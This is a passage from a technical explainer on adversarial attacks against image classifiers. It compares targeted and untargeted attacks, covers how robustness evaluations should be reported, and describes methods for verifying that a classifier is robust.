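On test sets of 10,000 images, the differences are 46, 63 and 22 images. They are small, but Gowal and colleagues tuned the ordinary search for each classifier and kept MultiTargeted at fixed settings, which favours the ordinary search. (Their abstract credits MultiTargeted with 44.03% and 88.36% on the first and third classifiers. Those figures belong to a combined attack that adds runs on the score gap and uses about 11% more computation.)

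They attribute the reversal on MNIST to a lack of local linearity. Where the scores curve, a run aimed at a reachable class can still stop at a local maximum, and the remedy is to restart from another point. MultiTargeted divides its starts among nine target classes, so each class gets only a ninth of them.

To measure linearity, they computed the gradient of every logit at a hundred random inputs within the budget around a test image. In a linear network, a logit's gradient is the same at every input. The gradients of the CIFAR-10 networks were concentrated in a few directions, while those of the MNIST networks were more spread out. The MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel is also about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, so the logits have more room to curve.

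They also trained two MNIST networks. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on the smaller network, which was closer to linear (73.56% against 74.13%), and the weaker attack on the larger one (92.96% against 91.98%). The results fit the theorem, but three MNIST networks are weak evidence, and the small one differs from the others in size and robustness as well as linearity.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, also concluded that an attack on the score gap can miss classes that would have led to success, because the maximum in the gap selects only one rival at each step. In their 20-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was 48.27% with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the score gap and 51.36% when they raised g_t − g_y for one class at a time. The order was the same on three other data sets. Attacking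 one class at a time requires several runs per image, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

### The cost of trying every class

Suppose each run takes 100 steps, and each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The table gives the number of passes for an image on which every run fails. If a run succeeds, the attacker can stop early.

| Strategy | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
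|---|---|---|
| one run on the score gap | 200 | 200 |
| one run for every wrong class | 1,800 | 199,800 |
| one run for each of nine chosen classes | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Trying every class is practical with ten classes, but with 1,000 it takes 111 times as much computation, so the attacker has to choose which ones to try. The simplest rule is to try the classes with the highest scores at x0. Gowal and colleagues found that aiming at only the top two worked better than the ordinary search on three of their four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Gao and colleagues try a few of the highest-scoring classes in order and stop at the first success, which saved 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

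AutoAttack aims both its APGD attack on the DLR loss and its minimum-norm attack, FAB, at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It uses targeted FAB partly to save memory. The untargeted version linearises the boundaries between y and all K − 1 other classes at every step, which requires the gradients of all the scores and is impractical with many classes. The targeted version linearises only the boundary between y and t, so the computation and memory it needs per step do not depend on K.

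The other reason to aim at particular classes is that it often makes the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that aiming gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for APGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest difference was 12.48 percentage points, on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. This comparison favours the aimed attacks, which had nine runs per image, while the untargeted ones had five random starts. On MNIST the untargeted versions were usually stronger despite having fewer runs, as in the tests by Gowal and colleagues.

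### Choosing classes by distance

Scores alone do not identify the nearest class, as the linear formula shows, and an attack limited to the top nine of 999 can miss the one class that is within reach. The attack that Melamed and colleagues built on that formula, called MALT, computes the gradients at x0 of the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes. It then ranks these classes by

(g_y(x0) − g_t(x0)) / ‖∇g_y(x0) − ∇g_t(x0)‖

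and runs APGD against the nine with the smallest ratios. In two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded, the successful classes had only the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

This ranking assumes that linear approximations based on the gradients at x0 stay accurate all the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues checked this by comparing the real scores along the path to an adversarial example with the linear approximation at x0. The two were usually close, although less so for the class that ranked 52nd.

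MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack succeeded. Across four CIFAR-100 classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers, robust accuracy under MALT was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. On the 5,000 ImageNet images used, MALT succeeded on one to three more images per classifier. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one classifier tested.

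The more important difference is speed. MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. In the worst case, MALT needs 1,900 passes per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. MALT needs fewer because it runs only targeted APGD and omits AutoAttack's other three attacks, above all Square Attack with its 5,000 passes. The ranking itself doesn't reduce the number of passes, since AutoAttack's targeted APGD runs take only 1,800.

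Omitting those attacks is safe only if the gradients are informative. None of them was needed in the MALT tests, where the classifiers were among the most robust on RobustBench. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD left a robust accuracy of 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%.

### Targets or more random starts?

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to try more targets or more random starts. These options can be compared directly in the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, because a program allocated the 12,000 queries per input by measured benefit. It divided them as follows:

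| Norm | First untargeted runs | Further random starts | Aimed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Aimed runs received a large share in ℓ0 and ℓ2 but almost none in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ result is surprising, since most of the evidence for aiming comes from ℓ∞ attacks. A possible explanation is that the several algorithms and losses already in the ensemble found the same successes. The program also optimised the whole robustness curve rather than the result at one budget.

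A better untargeted loss can also make aiming less necessary. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, raise the gap between probabilities, p_j − p_y, where j is the strongest rival. Its gradient is

p_y∇CE_y − p_j∇CE_j

so each step combines the untargeted cross-entropy direction, which takes all the rivals into account, with a targeted direction towards the current leader. This is the same kind of gap that failed in more than half of Carlini and Wagner's tests. But Xie and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero.

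Their single attack came close to AutoAttack's results on 29 defended classifiers while taking about 3% of the time. They then tried adding one other attack. Aimed APGD runs helped the most, lowering the robust accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points. Together, the two attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 classifiers, in a quarter of the time. Aimed runs therefore still find a few successes that a very good untargeted search misses.

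### Drifting between classes in black-box attacks

An attack on the score gap can fail because it moves towards the highest-scoring wrong class even when it cannot reach that class. Black-box attacks that only try to lower p_y have a different problem, which *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) calls class drift. These attacks don't favour any particular wrong class, so the probability taken from y can go to one class after one step and to others after the next. No wrong class then gains enough to overtake y, and the attacker wastes queries.

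Suppose class y has a probability of 0.60, its strongest rival has 0.20, and twenty other classes share the remaining 0.20. One change moves 0.05 from y to the strongest rival. Another moves 0.06 from y to the twenty other classes. An attack that lowers p_y would favor the second change because it reduces p_y more, but the first does more to close the gap between y and its strongest rival. It reduces the difference in their logits from 1.10 to 0.79, while the second reduces it only to 0.99. An attack that uses a score-gap loss therefore drifts less between classes, because a change must bring the leading rival closer to y to count as progress. The attack can still switch to another class when the leading rival changes.

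Tariolle and Yger's remedy is to run an untargeted attack for a few steps, identify the most probable wrong class, and raise that class's probability for the rest of the attack. Switching at any point from 5 to 500 iterations gave similar results. They tested the method on five ordinary ImageNet classifiers with 100 images each and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. SimBA, one of the attacks tested, tries one small change at a time and keeps it if p_y falls. The table gives the success rates on ResNet-50, the classifier with the largest gains, within 10,000 iterations for the first two attacks and 5,000 for the third. In the last column, the attacker knows from the start which class the untargeted attack would eventually reach.

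| Attack | Untargeted | With the switch | Class known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits, which estimates gradients | 25% | 24% | 25% |

Across all five classifiers, the switch reduced the average number of iterations by 29.5% for Square Attack (from 1,076 to 759) and by 4.8% for SimBA, with each failed run counted as using the full budget. Most of the reduction for Square Attack came from runs that succeeded only with the switch.

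Square Attack normally uses the score gap, but Tariolle and Yger replaced it with cross-entropy to make the drift visible. With a limit of 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, the switch raised the cross-entropy version's success rate from 85.0% to 98.0%. The score-gap version reached 98.7% without the switch, and the switch did not improve it. It also averaged 1,453 iterations, compared with 1,791 for cross-entropy with the switch.

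Tariolle and Yger argue that the score gap cannot simply replace their method, because it requires the logits. But an attacker who sees the probabilities can compute the score gap from their logarithms. SimBA and Square Attack with cross-entropy use probabilities, so switching their loss to the score gap seems simpler than Tariolle and Yger's method, although they did not test this on SimBA.

Which class the attack aims at matters more than whether it commits to one. When the target was a random wrong class, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the untargeted results. Aiming from the start at the class with the second-highest score on the original image worked almost as well as the switch. The method never changes its target once it has committed, so it can also get stuck on a class it cannot reach.

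The switch made no significant difference on two classifiers trained to resist attacks. On the larger one, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using its whole budget for about four in five images, which left few cases where a better direction could help. All the tests used 1,000 classes. The gain may be smaller with ten, because the probability taken from y is spread over fewer classes.

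## How much harder is a targeted attack, and what does each kind of test show?

Researchers disagree about which kind of attack is "stronger". Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Lindqvist's *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) concludes from experiments that targeted attacks are much weaker, and cites *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) for the same view.

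Carlini and Wagner measure what an attacker can achieve. An attacker who can produce any chosen class can also produce some wrong class, but the reverse does not hold. Lindqvist instead counts how many inputs a classifier still gets right under attack. An attack that must reach one particular class usually leaves more inputs correctly classified than one that may end in any wrong class.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state that targeted attacks are harder for an attacker, while robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, likewise conclude that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. This follows because every targeted success is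 also an untargeted success.

A targeted attack can succeed much less often than an untargeted one. In the three-class example with an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker who starts from (0, 0) can reach class 2 but not class 3. If an evaluator chose between these two targets at random, the input would look robust half of the time, even though an untargeted attack always succeeds. Now suppose that there are 1,000 classes and that every image has exactly one wrong class within reach. A perfect untargeted search would succeed on every image, while a perfect search for a random wrong class would succeed on about one image in a thousand.

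### Success rate and accuracy

A targeted test produces two figures. The target success rate is the share of inputs for which the classifier outputs the target class, and the accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly. They need not add up to 100%, because an attack can miss its target and still cause an error. If the untargeted search is perfect and has the same budget, then

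accuracy under untargeted attack ≤ accuracy under targeted attack ≤ 100% − target success rate

Lindqvist's results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network go in this direction. The network's accuracy without an attack was 84.3%.

| Attack | Accuracy, random target | Accuracy, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| the same with κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| projected gradient descent, budget 8/255 | 44.9% | 10.9% |
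| fast gradient sign method, budget 0.3 | 46.4% | 17.6% |

The targeted figures in the first two rows are hard to believe. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on their own undefended CIFAR-10 network, it reached a random target on every image, which would mean an accuracy of 0%. Lindqvist used 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, but Carlini and Wagner report that 1,000 steps were nearly always enough to get close to the best result. In Lindqvist's runs with κ = 40, the network was more accurate under attack than without one, which cannot happen if the attack reaches wrong classes. The most likely explanation is a fault in these runs.

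The third row is more credible evidence. Projected gradient descent with seven steps left about four times as many images correctly classified when it targeted a random class as when it was untargeted.

### How much farther away is a chosen class?

Minimum-norm attacks measure difficulty more directly. Carlini and Wagner used the logit gap as the loss, with the change of variables described earlier. On handwritten digits, their attack needed a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest target class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest, which is about three times the distance for the easiest. The attack always succeeded, so these averages don't exclude any failed attempts.

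Part of that ratio may come from the search rather than the classifier. The final version of the attack, which can also start from several random points, gave 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 on the same kind of images. The distance fell by 57% for the hardest target and 30% for the easiest, so the ratio between them shrank from 3.1 to 1.9. A weak search seems to exaggerate how much harder a targeted attack is.

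The table gives the final attack's mean distances for the easiest, random and hardest targets, in that order. None of the networks had a defence.

| Images | ℓ0 (pixels changed) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 |
| ImageNet | 48 / 410 / 5,200 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |

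(The easiest and hardest ImageNet figures come from samples of 100 targets, although Carlini and Wagner label them "untargeted" and "least likely".)

On ImageNet, the hardest target needed 2.5 times the change of the easiest in ℓ∞, 7 times in ℓ2 and more than 100 times in ℓ0. The ratio is plausibly smallest in ℓ∞ because the attacker can change every pixel, so a slightly larger change to each has a large combined effect on the scores. An ℓ0 attacker has to change additional pixels, having already used the most effective ones. The wider spread on ImageNet may also come partly from its larger number of classes, because with more possible targets, the smallest distance tends to be smaller and the largest tends to be larger.

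Flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel changes its brightness by one step, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner say this is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label, but their averages support that only for the easiest targets. Random targets needed about 1.5 steps on average, and the hardest needed about 2.5.

Fixing the target class lowers the success rate of a simple attack much more than that of a thorough one. Carlini and Wagner tested the one-step fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with many perturbation sizes. It succeeded on every image when untargeted, on only 2% with random targets, and on none when the target was the least likely class. An iterative version succeeded on 100%, 99% and 98% in the same three settings. The target classes were nearly always reachable, but rarely along the single direction that the one-step method uses.

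These distances date from 2016 and may not hold for networks trained to resist attacks. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) measured median distances for targeted and untargeted attacks on several defended networks, and again the quality of the search mattered most for targeted attacks. In one targeted comparison, the paper's attack needed a median distance of 1.70, while an earlier attack needed 4.79. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) examines whether reaching a chosen label requires a significantly larger change, and treats this as a property of the classes' geometry.

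### Adversarial logit pairing

An ImageNet defence from 2018 shows how an evaluation with only targeted attacks can go wrong, although the goal turned out to be a small part of the problem. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify attacked images correctly. They added a penalty for differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version:

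training loss + λ × average of L(g(x0), g(x))

Here g(x) is the full list of logits, L measures how far apart two such lists are, and λ is the penalty's weight. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the reported accuracy under attack was 27.9% with the penalty and 3.9% for adversarial training without it. The attacks targeted a random class or the least likely class and took at most ten steps.

Engstrom and colleagues tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of steps in the released attack program from 20 to 100, which lowered the accuracy considerably. They then ran their own attack with random targets for up to 1,000 steps. The accuracy fell to 0.6%, with 98.6% of the images classified as the target class and 0.8% as another wrong class. An untargeted attack lowered the accuracy to 0.1%.

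Changing the attack's goal therefore accounted for only half a percentage point. With a long enough search, the defence failed against the kind of attack for which Kannan and colleagues had claimed robustness. In plots of the loss around test images, the defended network's surface was sometimes bumpier, which may explain why gradient descent needed more steps.

The two accuracy figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method in more settings. They found that it may provide some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. Two variants that need less computation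 only made the attacker's search harder.

Engstrom and colleagues also object to using targeted attacks during training. Standard adversarial training looks for the change to the input that most raises the loss for the correct class. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one other class, which may not produce the most damaging change. Training only against targeted attacks may therefore do little to prevent the errors that are easiest to cause.

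### The denoising networks

The attacker's goal did matter in another ImageNet comparison. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that small changes to an image's pixels produce large, noise-like changes in a network's intermediate values. They added blocks that smooth these values, for example by replacing each one with a weighted average over the whole image, and trained the network on targeted attacks. They compared it with a network that had the same basic design and training but no smoothing blocks.

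The test used random targets and allowed pixel changes of up to 16 brightness steps. It counted an image as correct whenever the network gave the right class, regardless of the target. The denoising network was about three percentage points more accurate under both the shortest and longest attacks.

| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
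| with denoising | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising network was also ahead by three points without any attack, which may explain most of its advantage. After 2,000 attack steps, it kept 65% of its original accuracy, and the standard network kept 63%.

Gowal and colleagues later ran untargeted tests on both networks. The denoising network was still ahead under their ordinary search. Under MultiTargeted, a stronger search that aims at one wrong class at a time but counts any error as a success, the two networks were equally accurate. The denoising network lost its lead only when the test combined the untargeted goal with the stronger search. Without an attack, the denoising network classified 66.8% of the 1,000 test images correctly and the standard network 64.1%, so the denoising network lost slightly more of its correct answers under attack.

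Gowal and colleagues remark that the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. They suggest that the denoising network has fewer wrong classes within reach, so a random target is less likely to be one of them. For example, two classifiers might make no errors without an attack and be vulnerable on the same 60% of images. On each vulnerable image, an attack can reach 300 of the 999 wrong classes in the first classifier and 200 in the second. A perfect untargeted attack reduces both to 40% accuracy. With random targets, the attack reaches its target on about 18% of images in the first and 12% in the second. If missed targets leave the output unchanged, the accuracies are 82% and 88%.

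A test with random targets measures how many wrong classes an attacker can obtain, averaged over images, while an untargeted test measures whether the attacker can obtain any. Reducing the number of reachable wrong classes helps against an attacker who needs a particular one, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants an error unless the number falls to zero.

### Is confusing two dog breeds a real error?

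Researchers who prefer targeted tests on ImageNet usually do so because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. Athalye and colleagues say, for example, that mislabeling a German shepherd as a Doberman may not be a meaningful error. They therefore used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but targeted attacks with random targets on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues cite this advice as their reason for using only targeted attacks in both training and testing.

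The advice was about evaluating attacks. Changing a classifier's label from one breed to another is weak evidence that a new attack is powerful, while changing it to an unrelated class is much stronger evidence. For a defence the reverse is true, as Athalye and colleagues say in the same passage. A defender who reports only random targets leaves out every error that an attacker could cause more easily, many of which may be serious.

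The set T of acceptable labels offers a better answer to the dog-breed objection. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds and that confusing them does not matter. For a picture of a dog, T would contain the other 900 classes, and the attacker could use whichever is easiest to reach. This test ignores confusion between breeds but still detects when an attack can get a dog classified as a cat, whereas a random target would be "cat" only once in 999 draws on average.

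The groups should depend on what the classifier is for. Two breeds may be interchangeable in a photo album but not in a program that identifies lost pets. Two speed limit signs may look alike, but a system that confuses them could be dangerous.

### Do the attacks carry over to another classifier?

An attacker without access to a classifier can attack a substitute, or *surrogate*, and hope that the attack transfers to the original. An untargeted attack transfers if the original classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack transfers only if it outputs the target class. The two classifiers' boundaries must therefore agree much more closely for a targeted attack to transfer.

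Suppose an attacker uses the three-class example as a surrogate and reaches class 3 at (1, 2.1), where the scores are 0, 0 and 0.1. A second classifier differs only in that g_2 is 3a − 2.8. Its scores at the same point are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so it outputs class 2. The attack still causes an error but misses its target. At (0, 4), where class 3 leads by 1 in the surrogate, the second classifier also outputs class 3. The larger the lead in the surrogate, the more the second classifier's scores can differ before the attack misses its target.

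Kurakin and colleagues say that the share of adversarial examples that transfer, meaning they also fool a second network, ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two networks and the data. In the competition they describe, the organisers first ran every attack and then tested the resulting images on every defence. It is reasonable to call targeted attacks "weaker" in such a setting, because a small difference between the networks can make them fail and the attacker cannot correct the images.

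Raising the required margin κ can make up for some of the difference. Carlini and Wagner tested both targeted and untargeted transfer between two ordinary networks and found that κ = 20 was enough for their attacks to transfer. But this was an easy case, because both networks were digit classifiers with the same design and ten classes.

On ImageNet, the choice of loss strongly affects targeted transfer. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, note that targeted transfer remains difficult despite the success of untargeted transfer. They followed the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then stopped. Further steps only lowered the logits together, so they improved transfer little. When the attack instead raised the target's logit directly, the lead kept growing and the images fooled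 a second network, VGG-16, much more often.

This is partly because the weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − p_t. With two classes, that sum is 0.0025 when the target leads by 6 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ when it leads by 20. An attack on the surrogate alone can stop at that point, but a larger lead still helps a transfer attack.

Weng and colleagues propose three ways to keep the lead growing:

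- Divide all the logits by a constant T, such as 5 or 20, before the softmax. If the lead would otherwise stop growing at 10, with T = 5 it can reach about 50.
- Divide the logits by the current gap between the highest two. Once the target is in front, its rescaled lead is always 1, so p_t stays below about 0.73 and the weights do not vanish.
- Ignore the lengths of the vectors and minimise the angle between the network's last-layer values for the image and the weight vector of the target class.

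A vanishing gradient is at most part of the explanation, because the iterative attacks this work builds on use only the gradient's sign. Dividing by T also changes the gradient's direction. If two rivals' logits trail the target's by 10 and 15, cross-entropy weights the nearer rival about 148 times as heavily as the other, but with T = 5 the ratio is only 2.7. The attack then moves the input away from many classes at once, which should help if a different class is the strongest rival in the second network.

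*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that targeted attacks transfer consistently better when they manipulate a network's intermediate values instead of its final logits, so changing the loss is no longer the most effective approach. This may be because networks are more alike in what their earlier layers compute than in their exact decision boundaries.

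### What a report of results should state

A success rate means little unless the evaluator says whether the attack had to reach a chosen class, and whether the rate is the share of inputs that reached that class or the share that were misclassified in any way. For the attack by Engstrom and colleagues, 98.6% of inputs reached the chosen class and 99.4% were misclassified. The difference is much larger for attacks that often miss their target.

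A report on targeted attacks also needs to state how targets were chosen and how many classes there are. A random target has a 1 in 9 chance of being the easiest one with ten classes, but a 1 in 999 chance with 1,000. The measured risk depends on how the evaluator averages, too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* distinguishes the risk for one pair of original and target classes, the risk for one target averaged over all original classes, and the average over all pairs. A malware detector's designers may care most about the risk for the single target "harmless", which an average over all pairs would hide if there were many other classes.

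A stated perturbation budget must include the norm as well as the size. Test results should also include the number of attack steps and random starts, since the logit pairing defense looked robust against a ten-step attack but not against a 1,000-step one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying both targeted and untargeted attacks, because lowering the correct class's score and raising another class's score are different search problems.

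Transfer results need to be reported with the source network and a clear denominator. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), the same method had an average success rate of 89.9% when the source was ResNet-50 and 98.4% when it was VGG-16, and its lead over the best competing method was 6.5 points with one source and 19.1 with the other. Such rates are comparable only between attacks with the same goal. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate using only inputs that both classifiers label correctly and on which the attack fools the source. Suppose an attack fools the source on half of the inputs that both classifiers label correctly, and 80% of those successes also fool the second classifier. The transfer rate is then 80%. Dividing by all the correctly labeled inputs would give 40%, which mixes how well the attack transfers with how well it works on the source.

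## How can one show that no allowed input satisfies the constraint?

As explained earlier, a failed search does not prove that a classifier is robust. A proof has to cover every allowed input, so it starts from the opposite of the attacker's condition. An untargeted attack needs an allowed input with v_y(x) ≥ 0. No such input exists if

g_y(x) − g_j(x) > 0 for every rival j and every allowed x

One can minimise g_y − g_j over the allowed inputs separately for each of the K − 1 rival classes j. If every minimum is positive, no allowed input satisfies the constraint. In the three-class example with x0 = (0, 0) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, the minimum is 0.3 for g_1 − g_2 and about 1.73 for g_1 − g_3, so no untargeted attack can succeed.

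Ruling out a single target t requires v_t(x) > 0 throughout, which means that

for every allowed x, some rival j has g_j(x) > g_t(x)

The rival that beats t may change from one input to the next, so this problem can't be split into a separate problem for each rival. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 2.2 is slightly too small to reach class 3 from (0, 0), since the distance is about 2.24. But neither class 1 nor class 2 outscores class 3 everywhere in the allowed disc. Class 3 outscores class 1 at (1.55, 1.55), where the scores are 0, 1.65 and 0.1, and outscores class 2 at (0, 1), where they are 0, −3 and −2.

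One way to complete the proof is to split the disc along the line a = 1. To the left of the line, a + b is at most 2.96, so class 1 always scores higher than class 3. To the right, 2a − b is at least 0.04, so class 2 always scores higher than class 3.

Another way is to use the weighted average (5/6)g_1 + (1/6)g_2 from the linear solution. It exceeds g_3 by 2.5 − 0.5a − b, which is at least 0.04 throughout the disc, so g_1 or g_2 must exceed g_3 at every allowed input. In a linear machine with a norm bound, some fixed weighted average of the other classes' scores always suffices for this proof when no allowed input reaches the target class. With nonlinear scores there may be no such average, and one then has to divide the allowed inputs into pieces and prove the claim on each.

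### Bounding how fast the lead can shrink

If class y leads by 3 points and its lead shrinks by at most 2 points per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can remove it. The largest possible rate of change is called the *Lipschitz constant*. Hein and Andriushchenko turn this idea into a guarantee for any classifier with smooth scores. Let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇g_y − ∇g_j‖_q within distance R of x0, where ℓq is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The output cannot change if the perturbation is smaller than both R and

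the smallest value of (g_y(x0) − g_j(x0)) / L_j(R) over all j ≠ y

The proof adds up the change in g_y − g_j along the straight path from x0 to x and applies Hölder's inequality at each point. The guarantee can't exceed R because L_j(R) only covers slopes within distance R of x0, but one may choose the R that gives the largest guarantee. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar theorem that requires only Lipschitz continuity, so it also covers ReLU networks.

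For a linear machine, L_j(R) is ‖w_y − w_j‖_q for every R, so the bound equals the exact distance given by the earlier formula. For curved scores, the bound is smaller than the exact distance. In the two-class example with the score 2x² + x − 1, the input −1.5 has a score of 2 and lies 0.5 from the boundary. The steepest slope within distance R is 5 + 4R, and the best choice of R guarantees a distance of only about 0.32. The bound is smaller partly because the steepest slope is on the side away from the boundary, and partly because the score flattens toward the boundary while the bound uses the steepest slope for the whole distance.

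A global Lipschitz constant would be useless here because the slope grows without limit. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that even an ideal robust classifier has sharp transitions between classes, and a global constant reflects those transitions rather than the flat regions around most inputs. In their experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than those from the global method.

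It also helps to bound the slope of the difference between two scores instead of adding separate bounds for each. At (0, 4) in the three-class example, class 3 leads class 2 by 4. Dividing this lead by the slope of the difference, √5, gives the exact distance to their boundary, 1.79. Dividing it by the sum of the two scores' slopes, 3 and √2, would give only 0.91.

L_j(R) is hard to compute for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula for one hidden layer and say that the computation their technique requires grows rapidly with more layers.

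### Encoding the network exactly

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is linear once we fix which ReLUs are active. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this to write the problem as a *mixed-integer programme*, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Let z be the value entering a ReLU and h = max(z, 0) the value leaving it, and suppose z lies between l and u for all allowed inputs. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Otherwise the ReLU is *unstable* and needs a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

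h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

Setting s = 1 forces h = z, and setting s = 0 forces h = 0. Tighter limits l and u leave fewer unstable ReLUs and so fewer switches.

The solver then looks for an allowed input that meets the attack's condition. A targeted attack adds only K − 1 linear inequalities, all of which must hold. Checking whether t is reachable therefore takes a single mixed-integer programme rather than one for each rival class.

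For an untargeted attack, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable m for the highest score among the rivals and require g_y < m. To make m equal to the maximum, they give each rival a switch s_j, require the switches to add up to 1, and impose

m ≥ g_j and m ≤ g_j + (1 − s_j)M_j for every rival j

where M_j is a large enough constant. The switch that is on selects the rival whose score m must equal. A rival needs no switch if its highest possible score is no greater than another rival's lowest. Suppose x0 is (2, 0), in class 2, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Class 3 scores at most −0.2 there and class 1 always scores 0, so only class 1 needs checking.

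Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, encode the "or" with extra ReLUs instead:

the sum of max(g_j − g_y, 0) over all j ≠ y must exceed ν

The sum is positive exactly when some rival beats y, but the constraint requires it to exceed a small positive threshold ν, which excludes attacks that succeed only narrowly. At (1.02, 0) in the three-class example, class 2 leads by 0.06, so the point does not count as a success if ν = 0.1. If the solver finds no solution, the proof shows only that no rival leads by more than ν.

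Gambella and colleagues find a more serious version of this problem in two earlier encodings. Their conditions for misclassification are so strict that a failed search doesn't prove that no allowed input is misclassified. Such conditions are safe for an attack, because any input that meets them is still misclassified, but a proof needs a condition that every misclassified input meets, even if some correctly classified inputs meet it too.

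Tjeng and colleagues used their encoding to compute the exact robust accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example or a classification error for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest were robust. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for at least half of the images the solver never had to try different switch settings. The network had been trained in a way that made it unusually easy to verify.

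### Why no method is fast on every network

Each unstable ReLU has two possible states, so a network with n of them may require checking 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. One can easily check a proposed solution by running the network, but no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

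Their proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. A small change to their construction turns this into a question about an attack with two classes:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
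2. For each clause, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3), where q_1 to q_3 are the values of its three terms. The result is at most 1, and it equals 1 when at least one term is true.
3. Let g_2 be the sum of the clause values minus a penalty of min(p, 1 − p) for each variable p. ReLUs can compute this penalty, which is 0 only when p is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Let g_1 be the number of clauses.

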